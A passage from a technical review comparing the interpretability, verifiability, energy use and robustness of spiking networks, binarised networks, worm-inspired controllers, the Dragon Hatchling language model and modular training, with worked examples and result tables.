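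Conventional ReLU networks have the same problem. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) applied the same dropping procedure to networks with 15 or 20 hidden neurons, trained to tell two digits apart. On average, an explanation took 53 seconds to compute and contained 64% of the pixels, or about 500. The explanations of a 1 did not follow its shape, because some handwritten 3s cover the same area and the explanation has to rule them out.

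The order of the search affected the explanation here, too. Starting from the top left corner removed the top of the image and kept the bottom, while starting with the pixels farthest from the centre gave a different explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues acknowledge that a logically perfect result may give users no reasonable hint of why the network chose its answer.

The spiking networks' explanations were shorter, but this is weak evidence in favour of spikes because Kar and colleagues used a different set of digits, on-or-off pixels instead of shades of grey, and weights that disconnect some pixels. Their explanations grew to between 280 and 437 pixels in the ten-digit networks.

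Abductive explanations are much easier to read when the inputs are few and have names. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four conventional networks to predict the party of members of the US Congress from 16 votes. For one Republican, each network's explanation contained only three to five votes, which a political scientist could assess quickly. The Pac-Man explanations were short for the same reason. Kar and colleagues say their method can also be applied to a network's intermediate features. That might give shorter explanations, but an explanation such as "hidden neurons 3 and 7 fired" means little until someone finds out what those neurons detect.

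### Binary values without spikes

The networks that receive a single black-and-white image run for just one time step. They have no stored potential and no spike timing, so a neuron fires if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches the threshold. Yang and colleagues define a neuron in a binarised neural network, a non-spiking network whose units output one bit, as true exactly when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b ≥ 0

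If b is minus the threshold, the two rules are the same, except that Yang and colleagues permit only the weights 1 and −1, while Kar and colleagues also permit 0. Kar and colleagues cite earlier work that computed abductive explanations for binarised networks by compiling the networks into decision diagrams. The logical advantage thus comes from the binary values, which a network can have without spiking.

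Running the network for several steps improved accuracy by about 1 to 3 percentage points on three digits and 5 to 6 on ten. Some of that gain may come from Poisson coding, which preserves shades of grey that the black-and-white images lose. But the extra steps make the logic harder, because every neuron needs another variable at each step.

Binarised networks also have better tools. Yang and colleagues built a solver that handles a neuron's counting rule directly. In the three-input example, if the neuron fired and c was silent, the solver immediately infers that a and b fired. When it concludes that no counterexample exists, it also writes a proof that a separate, verified program can check. In their tests, the solver gave certified answers to 99% of such queries, compared with 62% for the best earlier method. A related tool estimates how many inputs would change the answer, and gave certified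 results for 86% of queries, compared with 4% before.

Solvers make mistakes, so their proofs are worth checking separately. Yang and colleagues found a bug in their own solver this way. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest for software that verifies conventional networks, in which three of the seven tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample.

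### Verifying spiking networks

The same solvers can test whether a network is robust. An abductive explanation fixes some inputs and lets the others take any value, whereas a robustness proof lets all the inputs vary only slightly. In both cases the solver searches for a permitted input that changes the answer.

*SMT-Based Modeling and Verification of Spiking Neural Networks* encoded spiking networks for the solver Z3, which Kar and colleagues also used. Seong, Kim and Ko (2024) found in *Towards Efficient Formal Verification of Spiking Neural Network* that this approach scales poorly when a pixel's brightness determines how many spikes it produces. With 10 hidden neurons and five time steps, 13 of 14 attempts on images of clothing had not finished after more than 41 hours.

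Seong and colleagues then gave each pixel a single spike, with brighter pixels firing earlier, and allowed an attacker only to shift spike times. This left far fewer possible attacks to check, and the solver finished every case at this size. With 20 hidden neurons, it still took an average of 4.7 hours to prove that the answer for a handwritten digit would not change if one spike moved by one step. Kar and colleagues had avoided timing codes because those need more time steps to reach high accuracy, which would have given the solver more variables.

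Seong and colleagues went much further by abandoning the solver and running the network on every permitted input. For a total shift of one step, an image of 784 pixels has at most 1,568 altered versions. Checking them all took about five seconds for a network with 512 hidden neurons and 256 time steps. A total shift of two steps gives up to 1.2 million versions, which took 29 minutes to check. Three steps give up to 640 million, which would take more than ten days at the same speed. Dikmen's exhaustive test of the speech classifier provides the same kind of proof for the recordings that no single move caused it to misclassify.

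A faster but less precise approach computes bounds. If a certainly fires, b might fire and c is silent, the three-input neuron receives one or two spikes, so its output is uncertain. If it already has a stored potential of 1, the total is at least 2 and it certainly fires. *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) adapted two such methods from conventional networks and used them in training. This cut errors under attack by up to 37.7%, with a 3.7% loss of accuracy on unattacked inputs.

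*RSC-SNN* (2024) shows that Poisson coding is equivalent to randomised smoothing, an existing technique that classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. This equivalence explains why networks that use Poisson coding resist attacks. On this account, the protection comes from noise in the input, not from the spiking neurons.

Some researchers verify spiking circuits whose neurons fire at random. *Probabilistic Modeling of Spiking Neural Networks with Contract-Based Verification* (2025) uses formal proofs for medium-sized circuits, such as neurons that inhibit each other, and simulation for large ones. *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) identifies a shared limitation of earlier methods, which is that the number of possible states grows rapidly as neurons are added. If each neuron had ten possible states, six neurons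 would have a million combinations.

Conventional networks are much larger. The table compares Seong and colleagues' results on handwritten digits with those of the leading tool in the 2025 contest.

| Network | Size | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking, checked with a solver | 20 hidden neurons, 5 steps | 4.7 hours per robust image, for a total shift of one step | Seong and colleagues |
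| Spiking, checked exhaustively | 512 hidden neurons, 256 steps | 29 minutes per image, for a total shift of two steps | Seong and colleagues |
| Conventional, for avoiding aircraft collisions | 300 neurons | All 186 properties settled, with a limit of 116 seconds each | Kaulen and colleagues |
| Conventional image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million parameters | 64.5% of 200 properties settled, with a limit of 100 seconds each | Kaulen and colleagues |

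The largest spiking network in the table has about 400,000 weights, and its guarantee covers only tiny changes in timing. The contest also included binarised traffic-sign classifiers with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters and a conventional image classifier with 138 million. Their inclusion does not mean that the tools could verify them. The properties for the conventional classifier cover changes ranging from one pixel to the whole image.

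More researchers work on conventional networks, which may account for part of the gap. Seong and colleagues also explain that verifying a spiking network has to cover time as an additional dimension, and that the network's abrupt jumps rule out most of the approximations that make conventional networks tractable to verify. Binary spikes make the logic of a single neuron simple, but they have not yet made whole spiking networks easier to verify.

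## Brain-inspired wiring and activity that promise readable parts

Some brain-inspired designs use no spikes but borrow other features of nervous systems, such as a wiring diagram, sparse activity or connections that strengthen with use. Their designers hope a person can look at a single neuron or synapse and recognise what it represents.

### A worm's reflex as a controller

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons with about 8,000 connections. When someone taps its dish, a small circuit makes it move forwards or backwards. Touch-sensing neurons send signals to a few types of interneuron, including AVA and AVB, which compete. The worm moves forwards if AVB is more active and backwards if AVA is. In *Neuronal Circuit Policies*, Lechner, Hasani and Grosu (2018) trained a model of this circuit to control machines.

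Most of the worm's neurons do not spike, so the model gives each one a continuous voltage v:

C dv/dt = G(V_rest − v) + incoming currents

C and G are constants. As in a leaky integrate-and-fire unit, the voltage drifts back to a resting level, but it never triggers a spike or a reset. The current through a chemical synapse is

g(V_sender) × (E − V_receiver)

where g depends on the sender's voltage and the constant E determines whether the connection excites or inhibits. If the receiver is at −60 millivolts, for example, an E of 0 gives a positive current of 60g and an E of −90 gives a negative one of 30g.

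To balance a pole on a cart, Lechner and colleagues assigned the pole's angle to two sensory neurons, one for each direction, and the cart's position to two others. A sensory neuron's voltage ranges from −70 millivolts for no signal to −20 for the maximum. When the pole leans halfway to its limit, one neuron is at −45 and the other at −70. The output for forward movement pushes the cart right, and the output for backward movement pushes it left.

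Training kept the worm's wiring and changed the strengths of the connections and the properties of the neurons. It used random search, which tries a random change and keeps it if the controller improves. The circuit learned four simulated tasks and how to park a real rover. Lechner and colleagues report that it performed as well as deep networks and that the functions of its neurons are interpretable.

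The inputs and outputs are readable because the designers chose what each one carries. The wiring also helps, since a reader can list every route from a sensor to a motor. But the interneurons are named after neurons in the worm, and after training has changed the connections, one such as AVB may do nothing comparable to its function there. A reader can learn what it does only from its activity.

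### Why a few neurons can be hard to read

Neural circuit policies (NCPs), a later design, keep the worm's order of sensory neurons, interneurons, command neurons and motor neurons, but engineers choose how many of each to use. Connections are sparse, and the input to a neuron also changes how quickly it reacts:

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f)x + fA

Here x is the neuron's state, τ and A are constants, and f depends on the input and the current state. With τ = 1 and no input effect (f = 0), x decays at a rate of 1. With f = 3, x approaches 0.75A at a rate of 4. An observer who sees only x cannot tell whether it reflects the latest input or an older one.

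Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* that a small network can also spread one property over several neurons. Suppose one neuron represents a pendulum's angle plus its velocity, and another represents the angle minus the velocity. Together they determine both quantities exactly, but neither neuron represents the angle or the velocity alone. A value of 0.3 in the first neuron could mean a motionless pendulum at an angle of 0.3 or an upright one moving at a velocity of 0.3.

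The small circuit may also be only the last part of a larger network. In a driving task set up by Wang and colleagues, a convolutional network with about 100,000 weights turned each camera image into 1,280 numbers, which then reached the NCP's eight command neurons. Understanding all eight neurons would not explain what the 1,280 numbers represent.

### A decision tree for every neuron

Wang and colleagues compared NCPs with five other types of controller. One was an ordinary fully connected network. The other four were recurrent networks, which carry information from one time step to the next. The GRU and LSTM are standard designs, while the ODE-RNN and CfC model continuous time. The researchers examined a similar number of neurons in each controller: four for balancing a pendulum, ten for a simulated running robot and eight for steering a car in a simulator.

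They ran each trained controller and recorded every neuron's response and the true state of the pendulum, robot or car. For each neuron, they fitted a small decision tree that predicts the response from the state. One path through a tree might be "angle below 0.2 and velocity above 1". The fewer paths a neuron's tree has, and the fewer conditions on each path, the shorter the neuron's explanation.

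They also measured whether different neurons specialise in different paths. Leaving out a correction for paths that tend to occur together, their information gap for a path is

[I(best neuron; path) − I(second-best neuron; path)] / H(path)

where I and H are mutual information and entropy, as in the measure of leakage. A path that applies half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. If the best neuron provides 0.6 bits about it and the next best 0.2, the gap is 0.4. A large gap means that one neuron stands out as the place to look.

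The table gives averages for two of the tasks. The ± figures are the spread over five runs, which is available only for the running robot.

| Network | Gap, running | Paths per neuron, running | Gap, driving | Paths per neuron, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.18 ± 0.01 | 5.66 ± 0.46 | 0.14 | 4.88 |
| GRU | 0.18 ± 0.02 | 5.78 ± 0.39 | 0.16 | 3.88 |
| LSTM | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 5.62 ± 0.31 | 0.20 | 4.25 |
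| ODE-RNN | 0.19 ± 0.03 | 6.00 ± 0.50 | 0.16 | 5.25 |
| CfC | 0.16 ± 0.02 | 5.94 ± 0.15 | 0.14 | 5.50 |
| NCP | 0.22 ± 0.04 | 3.94 ± 0.25 | 0.39 | 4.12 |

The NCP's advantage is clearest on the running robot, where its explanations are shorter by much more than the spread between runs. It also leads on the information gap in that task, but by less than the spread between its own runs. In driving, its information gap is twice the next highest, but the GRU's explanations are slightly shorter, with fewer paths and fewer conditions per path. The GRU drove a little worse, covering 92% of the route without a crash compared with 100% for the NCP.

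On the pendulum, the NCP again had the largest gap, at 0.37 compared with 0.31 for the ODE-RNN, but the LSTM's neurons varied less while the same path applied. The ranking also depended on how the researchers built the trees. When they required each path to cover at least 20% of the data instead of 10%, the fully connected network had a larger gap than the NCP, at 0.38 compared with 0.34.

Wang and colleagues chose their measures of length because an earlier experiment had found that people respond more slowly to longer rules, but they did not have people read the trees for this comparison.

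A short explanation can also mean that a neuron does very little. One of the NCP's eight command neurons in the driving task responded so weakly to the car's state that its tree had no branches. Two others mostly followed the car's speed, which matters little for staying in lane. Wang and colleagues suspected from the trees that the controller didn't need these three neurons, so they removed neurons one at a time to check. The car still covered at least 97% of the route when any one of the three was removed, but between 3% and 29% when any one of the other five was.

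This is good evidence that the trees can identify which neurons matter, and it suggests that some of the NCP's explanations are short because they describe idle neurons. It doesn't show whether the rules correctly describe what the five important neurons do.

A robot's operator may see a neuron's response without knowing the true state, so Wang and colleagues trained a second tree to infer the path from the response. This tree worked less well than the first. For the NCP, the inferred conditions were true 47% of the time on the pendulum, 59% on the running robot and 60% in driving. The NCP did best on the first two tasks and the GRU on the third, at 62%. These inferences are too unreliable to show an operator what a controller is responding to as it runs.

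Some individual neurons were still informative. In the running robot, one command neuron's activity rose and fell with the phases of the gait. Another's peaked when the robot landed too early or began to flip forwards, and the robot's progress dropped right after the early-landing peaks. On the pendulum, different neurons specialised in different combinations of angle and velocity, but Wang and colleagues saw this in the other types of network too.

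The NCPs' wiring is a more likely reason for their good results than their neuron equations. The CfC is based on closely related equations but lacks the NCP's sparse four-layer wiring, and its explanations were among the longest in both tasks in the table. Wang and colleagues did not include a conventional network with equally few connections, so the worm's layout may have contributed nothing beyond sparseness. A search found no later study that repeats the comparison.

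### A memory made of synapses

The Dragon Hatchling applies similar ideas to language. Kosowski and colleagues trained versions with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and found that they predicted text about as well as same-sized transformers based on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

Its working memory is the most interesting part for interpretation. The trained weights stay fixed while the model reads, but a table σ, with one entry for each pair of neurons, changes with every character:

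σ_new = (σ_old + y xᵀ) U

Here y is the activity of the neurons in one layer, x is the activity in the next, and U fades or rotates older entries. If neuron i has an activity of 0.5 in the first layer and neuron j then has an activity of 0.8 in the second, their entry grows by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If U keeps 90% of each entry per character, that 0.4 shrinks to about 0.29 after three characters. When neuron j becomes active again, the entry passes a signal back towards neuron i, so the model retrieves what was active with j earlier in the text.

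Strengthening the connection between neurons that are active together is called Hebbian learning, after the psychologist Donald Hebb. Kosowski and colleagues call the entries synapses. Ordinary gradient descent, rather than the Hebbian rule, sets the permanent weights. In an online discussion of the paper, Kosowski and colleagues advise training the model in the usual way and then looking for the Hebbian rule in its short-term memory.

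Machine learning researchers call the same calculation linear attention, a simplified form of the attention mechanism in transformers. Unusually, the table's rows and columns here correspond to a very large number of neurons, whose activity is never negative and mostly zero, so each entry could have a recognisable meaning.

However, the version that Kosowski and colleagues trained never stores this table. The model in their synapse experiments has 49,152 neurons, so the full table would have about 2.4 billion entries per layer. Instead, the model stores a compressed table of about 12.6 million numbers, each of which blends many synapses, and the researchers reconstruct the synapses they want to study from the neurons' activity. A synapse in this model is therefore more like a feature that an interpreter computes than a component stored in the running software.

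### The currency synapse

Kosowski and colleagues trained this model to translate proceedings of the European Parliament. They picked two concepts common in the proceedings, currencies and countries, and searched for synapses whose values distinguished sentences that mention each concept from sentences that don't. They found a "currency synapse" that strengthened after both "British Pound" and "livre sterling", so it did not depend on the words of one language.

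They then had ChatGPT write 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that mentioned no currency. Across all 2,500 possible pairs of a currency sentence and a politics sentence, the currency sentence had the higher synapse value about 95% of the time. The probability of such a result by chance is below 10⁻¹⁴, so luck is not a plausible explanation even after a search through billions of synapses.

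The test shows that the synapse responds to currencies, but "monosemantic" means that it responds to nothing else. A synapse that responds to economic topics generally would also have passed the test, since the comparison sentences were about politics. Sentences about wages, banks or a pound of flour would have been a stricter control. Another check would be to search the whole training text for other passages that strengthen the synapse.

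A clear synapse does not imply clear neurons either. Suppose one neuron responds to currencies and football, and another to currencies and the weather. The synapse between them strengthens mainly when both are active, which is when the text mentions a currency. The synapse therefore tracks one concept even though both neurons are polysemantic. Researchers can look for such combinations of neurons in a conventional network too, but Kosowski and colleagues do not report running the same search on one of their transformers.

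They started with two common concepts and looked for synapses that matched, so the result also gives no estimate of how many synapses are readable. The rest of the table could be as hard to interpret as an ordinary layer.

They also did not change a synapse to see what happened. The evidence is a correlation, as it is for the groups of neurons that fire together in spiking networks, and the model might translate "livre sterling" equally well without its currency synapse. The experiment looks feasible because, apart from a normalisation step, each synapse makes a separate contribution to the compressed table. A researcher could subtract the currency synapse's contribution and compare the translations. If nothing changed, the model might be storing the same information in many other synapses.

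### What sparse activity and modules add

About 5% of the Dragon Hatchling's neurons are typically active at once. In another experiment, Kosowski and colleagues trained a four-layer model on sequences in which a random eight-letter word appeared eight times in a row. In the second layer, 4–7.5% of neurons were active while the model was memorising the word, and about 2.5% during the repetitions. The amount of activity therefore roughly indicates how predictable the text is for the model. It doesn't show what any neuron represents, and even during the repetitions about 1,600 of the model's 65,536 neurons were active.

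The trained weights are also modular, meaning that neurons form groups with more strong internal connections than chance would produce. Kosowski and colleagues kept the 46,820 strongest positive connections from a block of 67 million between 8,192 neurons, and the remaining network had a dense core and a sparser periphery. They found the expected pattern of strengths in 12 of the 16 blocks they examined. Such a map could help an interpreter decide where to look, but it doesn't show what the groups do, and the more than 99.9% of connections it omits may matter in combination.

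An experiment in merging models comes closer to testing whether the parts are independent. Kosowski and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish, then trained one copy further on French and another on Portuguese. They joined the two copies by placing their neurons side by side, with no further training. The merged model translated Spanish, French and Portuguese into English nearly as well as the specialised models. When it translated from English, it mixed the three languages, sometimes within one sentence. Evidently, the neurons for understanding a language kept working after the merge, but those for producing a language interfered with each other.

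So far, outside replications have tested only whether the model trains and how well it predicts text. SlayerLab's *BDH vs Linear-Attention Baselines* compares it with four other architectures at 25, 50 and 100 million parameters. The Dragon Hatchling had the lowest error at every size. At the smallest size, its loss on one processor was about 2.6, compared with 3.2 for the transformer. But its loss did not improve with size, and training was short. Kosowski and colleagues report a loss of 2.4 for a model based only on which letters tend to follow each other. The comparison is rough because the languages differ, but it suggests that none of the models in the replication had learned much.

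The same lab later trained a 25-million-parameter version on Polish text and reached a loss of 1.41. CodeSOTA's *Dragon Hatchling, trained in Polish* (2026) reports that the aim was only to check that the published design could be trained and generate text. Searches found no independent test of the concept synapses. A readable memory would be especially useful in newer versions such as *BDH-CQ* (2026), which is built to reason without writing out its steps.

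### Penalising long connections

Another approach changes how a conventional network is trained and leaves its units as they are. Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark introduced brain-inspired modular training in 2023. It draws on the observation that long connections are costly in a brain, so neurons that work together tend to be close together. The method gives every artificial neuron a position in space and adds a penalty for long connections:

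total loss = prediction loss + λ Σ d|w|

Here w is the weight of a connection, d is its length and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight of 0.5 over a distance of 1 adds a penalty of 0.5λ, while the same weight over a distance of 4 adds 2λ. If a nearby neuron can do the same job, training favours the shorter connection. The method also swaps neurons' positions when this shortens their connections, because gradient descent alone may leave a useful neuron stuck in the wrong place.

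Rearranging the neurons in an ordinary layer, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged, so a neuron's position doesn't matter until the penalty is added. Suppose a network has to compute a + b and c × d. Using the same neurons for both would require connections from all four inputs to one place, so two separate groups often incur a smaller penalty. In small networks that learned mathematical formulas, the method produced diagrams in which such groups were visible.

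The diagram makes an answer easier to trace because a reader can ignore the groups that are not connected to it, but the neurons within a group can still be polysemantic. If a task's parts all depend on each other, as they may in language, there may be no easy way to separate them. Researchers can test whether distance itself helps by comparing the method with a penalty of λ Σ |w|, which encourages small weights regardless of where the neurons are.

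### Whether the brain-like parts are needed

All of these designs are sparse and modular, but conventional networks can be too. Modular training already works on them, and Kosowski and colleagues cite a modified transformer in which only 8% of neurons are active. They attribute the Dragon Hatchling's sparse activity largely to ReLUs and its very wide layers.

Conventional networks can be much sparser than this. In Korznikov and colleagues' transformer, only about 0.1% of a layer's neurons are active for each word. The tests of that transformer's neurons and of Gao and colleagues' circuits also provide stronger evidence than any available for the worm-inspired controllers or the Dragon Hatchling, except for a test in which Wang and colleagues removed neurons from a single driving controller.

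Brain-like design may still be a practical way to get sparseness. The Dragon Hatchling became sparse without any penalty for activity, and Kosowski and colleagues report no loss of performance compared with GPT-2-style models. Gao and colleagues' sparse transformers need far more computing power than dense ones. But the Dragon Hatchling's 5% activity may not be sparse enough to separate concepts. Its Hebbian memory seems the feature most likely to add something beyond sparseness. Repeating the search for a currency synapse in a linear-attention transformer with equally sparse activity would show whether it does.

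## Energy use and robustness compared with transparency

Most engineers who choose neuromorphic chips want to save energy, and many engineers choose neurosymbolic designs for systems that have to follow rules or handle unfamiliar cases. These benefits could make a system worth using even if it were no easier to understand. They could also improve transparency indirectly, for example if a network that performs fewer computations leaves less to explain.

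### Where the energy savings come from

In an interview by Scallan (2026), *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing*, the neuromorphic researcher Oliver Rhodes describes two ways the hardware saves energy. Processors sleep until a spike arrives, and the chip stores values close to where it uses them, which reduces the energy needed to move data. Spikes also simplify the arithmetic because each one counts as 1, so the receiving unit only has to add the weight instead of multiplying.

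*Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026) gives the usual estimate for a layer with m inputs and n outputs:

conventional energy = m × n × 4.6 pJ

spiking energy = m × n × 0.9 pJ × firing rate × T

A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule. T is the number of time steps, and the firing rate is the share of those steps in which a unit fires. The two constants are the energy used by a multiplication with an addition and the energy used by an addition alone.

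With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the conventional layer uses 4.6 microjoules. A spiking layer that runs for four steps at a firing rate of 10% uses 0.36 microjoules, about 13 times less. At 32 steps and a firing rate of 20%, it uses 5.76 microjoules, more than the conventional layer. The two layers use the same energy when each input fires an average of 4.6 / 0.9 ≈ 5 times.

The result also depends on numerical precision. *SpikeAD* (2026) puts an 8-bit multiply-add at 0.3 pJ and an integer addition at 0.1 pJ. An 8-bit conventional layer would therefore use 0.3 microjoules, less than the first spiking layer's 0.36. If the spiking layer also uses integers, it needs only 0.04 microjoules and regains a sevenfold advantage. A comparison can favour spikes simply because the conventional network uses a number format that takes more energy to process.

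### What the simple estimate leaves out

*NAVIR* (2026) applies this kind of estimate to a speech recogniser and acknowledges that the estimate leaves out the energy used to access memory. A spiking unit has to read and update its membrane potential at every time step. The fuller formula in *SpikeQ* (2026) includes a term for the energy this uses, which grows with the number of neurons and time steps even if no neuron fires.

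*Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compares spiking networks with conventional networks that can represent the same number of values. A spiking unit that communicates through its spike count over T time steps can send any of T + 1 values, from 0 to T. A conventional unit can send the same value in log₂(T + 1) bits, rounded up. For T = 15, the conventional unit needs 4 bits, compared with 15 time steps for the spiking unit.

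One comparison of spiking and conventional networks assumes that sending a spike to a neighbouring core uses 3 pJ, since each spike travels as a separate message with routing information. A steady stream of data uses only 0.25 pJ per bit. With five time steps and a firing rate of 10%, an input to the spiking network sends half a spike on average, which uses 1.5 pJ. The equivalent input to the conventional network streams 3 bits, which uses 0.75 pJ. Once arithmetic and memory are included, the spiking network uses less energy at five steps only if its firing rate is below about 5.7%. Changing the assumed energy for moving data by up to 50% puts that limit between 3.4% and 10.8%.

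Yan and colleagues then measured firing rates in trained networks and used them in the model. The table shows their results for an image classifier with ten classes.

| Time steps | Accuracy of spiking network | Firing rate | Spiking energy ÷ conventional energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.1% | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 90.7% | 6.4% | 1.03 |
| 5 | 91.8% | 7.1% | 1.41 |
| 7 | 93.1% | 8.2% | 2.24 |

The only setting that saved energy had much lower accuracy than the others. The ratio was 3.8 for a spiking version of the language model Llama-2 7B with 15 time steps.

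Better chips or spike codes could reverse some of these results. If sending a spike took no more energy than sending a streamed bit, the spiking network would use less energy than the conventional one in all 12 image tests instead of one. Limiting each unit to at most one spike would make the spiking network use less energy in seven of the 12. *Sustainable AI* (2025) also finds that optimised implementations favour conventional networks unless spikes are very rare, but warns that comparisons on shared platforms may put spiking networks at a disadvantage. For transformers, *STEP* (2025) found that using spikes slightly reduced the energy needed for arithmetic but increased the energy needed for memory access by more.

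### Measurements on real chips

Measurements depend on fewer assumptions, but researchers still have to decide what to count. Meszaros, Knight and colleagues recognised spoken digits on a small graphics processor (GPU) and on Intel's Loihi 2 chip (*A Complete Pipeline for deploying SNNs with Synaptic Delays on Loihi 2*, 2025). Nesbit, Vergara and colleagues detected faults in a toy car from its sound on a server GPU and on a 16-chip Loihi 2 board (*Low-Power, Neuromorphic, Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Persistent Machine Monitoring*, 2026).

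| Task and what was counted | Loihi 2, millijoules | GPU, millijoules | Saving | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one recording at a time | 0.42 | 85.4 | 203× | Meszaros and colleagues |
| Digits, GPU processes 128 at once | 0.42 | 8.3 | 20× | Meszaros and colleagues |
| Car sounds, energy above idle | 0.043 | 5.35 | 126× | Nesbit and colleagues |
| Car sounds, total energy | 4.55 | 9.54 | 2.1× | Nesbit and colleagues |

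A voice-controlled device usually processes one command at a time, so the 203-fold saving is the relevant one. A data centre can process recordings in batches. Meszaros and colleagues expect 8-bit weights to make the GPU about four times better at batch processing, which could leave only about a fivefold saving.

In the car test, the board's idle power accounted for most of the total, and the model used only 74 of about 2,000 cores. Nesbit and colleagues project that a single-chip system would use 0.54 millijoules, about 18 times less than the GPU.

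Neither study compares a spiking network with a conventional one. Meszaros and colleagues ran spiking networks on both processors. Nesbit and colleagues used a conventional autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, which reproduces unfamiliar sounds poorly. Its layer sizes imply about 290,000 weights, and the chip performed about 300,000 synaptic operations per sound. The chip therefore seems to have used nearly every weight for each sound, so silent units can explain little of the saving. *Bridging Quantized Artificial Neural Networks and Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025) also shows that low-precision conventional networks can run on neuromorphic chips.

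*EdgeSpike* (2026) helps to separate the energy saved by the network from the energy saved by the chip. To recognise human activity from radar, a conventional 8-bit network on a microcontroller used 22.1 millijoules. A spiking network used 4.6 times less on a microcontroller and 47 times less on Loihi 2, so moving it to the neuromorphic chip cut its energy use by about another factor of ten. Neuroscience News' *Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain's Emotion Waves* (2026) describes a spiking system that used one-fortieth of the energy of a standard network, although spikes only halved the estimated computation. The remaining factor of 20 must have come from the hardware or from other differences between the networks.

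Other comparisons show no energy saving. For detecting faults in metal 3D printing, *Neuromorphic computing for anomaly detection in a laser powder bed fusion process* (2025) estimates 0.6 microjoules per inference on a GPU, 0.82 on the neuromorphic chip Loihi and 22 on another neuromorphic chip, SpiNNaker2. *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) found that moving data on and off the chip took 10 to 100 times as much energy for SpiNNaker2 as for ordinary processors.

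The claim that spiking networks are energy-efficient is much better supported than the claim that spikes make units readable, especially for small devices that process one input at a time.

### Noise, damage and adversarial inputs

Some spiking systems tolerate extensive damage. In *Intrinsic Numerical Robustness and Fault Tolerance in a Neuromorphic Algorithm*, Theilman and Aimone (2026) removed up to 32% of the neurons or 90% of the spikes from a spiking equation solver before its accuracy fell significantly. The emotion-recognition system was also more robust than competing systems to noise and muscle activity in brain recordings.

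Resilience to losing neurons can make a network harder to explain. If a third of the neurons can be removed without much effect, researchers will learn little from removing one at a time. They would have to remove neurons in groups, and there are far too many possible groups to test.

A network that tolerates damage may still be sensitive to noisy inputs. When Yan and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of about 3% of the brightness range to images, the accuracy of their five-step spiking networks fell by 9 percentage points on ten classes and by 17 on 100 classes.

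The evidence is most contested for adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neuromorphic Computing Paradigms Enhance Robustness through Spiking Neural Networks* that spiking can protect against them. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) reports that spiking networks with sparser gradients resist attacks better but are less accurate on ordinary inputs.

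Some of this apparent resistance may come from weak tests. Many tests rely on gradients to find harmful changes, and spikes have no usable gradient. Wang, Zhao and colleagues developed a more reliable test in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) and concluded that researchers had significantly overestimated the robustness of current spiking networks. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) also warns that common testing practice can create "a false sense of security".

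The same weakness affects gradient-based explanations, so a spiking network may seem robust partly because it is hard to analyse.

Small changes in timing can greatly affect a spiking network's answers. *Time Is All It Takes* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three spiking networks on recordings of hand gestures. Moving about 2.5% of a recording's spikes to other times, without adding or removing any, changed at least 98% of the correct answers. These changes were chosen deliberately, whereas most of the single moves in Dikmen's speech recordings were harmless.

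In the main test, the input recorded only whether any spike occurred at a given place and time. When it recorded the number of spikes instead, moving 4,000 of them changed 67% of one network's correct answers, down from 99%. Training that network on altered recordings did not solve the problem, because its accuracy on unaltered recordings fell from 95% to below 50%.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, identify neurons close to their threshold as a key weakness. If the threshold is 1, a neuron with a potential of 0.99 needs only 0.01 more to fire, while a neuron at 0.5 needs 50 times as much. In a simulation, anyone can list the neurons close to their thresholds without knowing what those neurons represent. A record of the spikes alone would not distinguish a neuron at 0.99 from one at 0.5.

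Robustness could also make explanations more stable. In *Visual explanations from spiking neural networks using inter-spike intervals*, Kim and Panda found that adversarial changes barely affected their Spike Activation Maps but greatly changed the Grad-CAM heatmaps of a conventional network. They suggest that processing over time corrects the disturbance. But they used a different explanation method for each network, so the methods may account for some of the difference. Their map also does not use the connections to the output, so it could stay the same even if the network's answer changed.

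### Less data, longer problems and rule compliance

Neurosymbolic systems can gain efficiency in a different way, because a rule can replace something the network would otherwise have to learn. To add two handwritten three-digit numbers, a purely neural system has to handle a million possible pairs of numbers, while a system with addition built in only has to recognise ten digits. Marra and colleagues expect rules to reduce the amount of data and the size of the network needed, but they call this a research hypothesis. They also warn that incorrect or overly strict rules can make a system worse.

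The evidence on generalisation is more concrete, though it comes from structured tasks. Marra and colleagues cite a neurosymbolic system that generalised from short sums to longer ones better than neural baselines did. It also did better when disks were added to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs.

An addition rule is as reliable for long numbers as for short ones, but it doesn't correct digits that a network misreads. If the network reads each digit correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it reads all six digits of two three-digit numbers correctly 94% of the time. For two 15-digit numbers, this falls to 0.99³⁰, or 74%, entirely because there are more digits to misread.

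Here the same rule helps the system generalise and makes its answers traceable. But a system can generalise without giving traceable answers. Marra and colleagues cite Neural Logic Machines, which learned from small sorting and graph problems and then solved larger ones. These machines use small neural networks as their logical operators, so they solve the larger problems without producing a rule that people can read.

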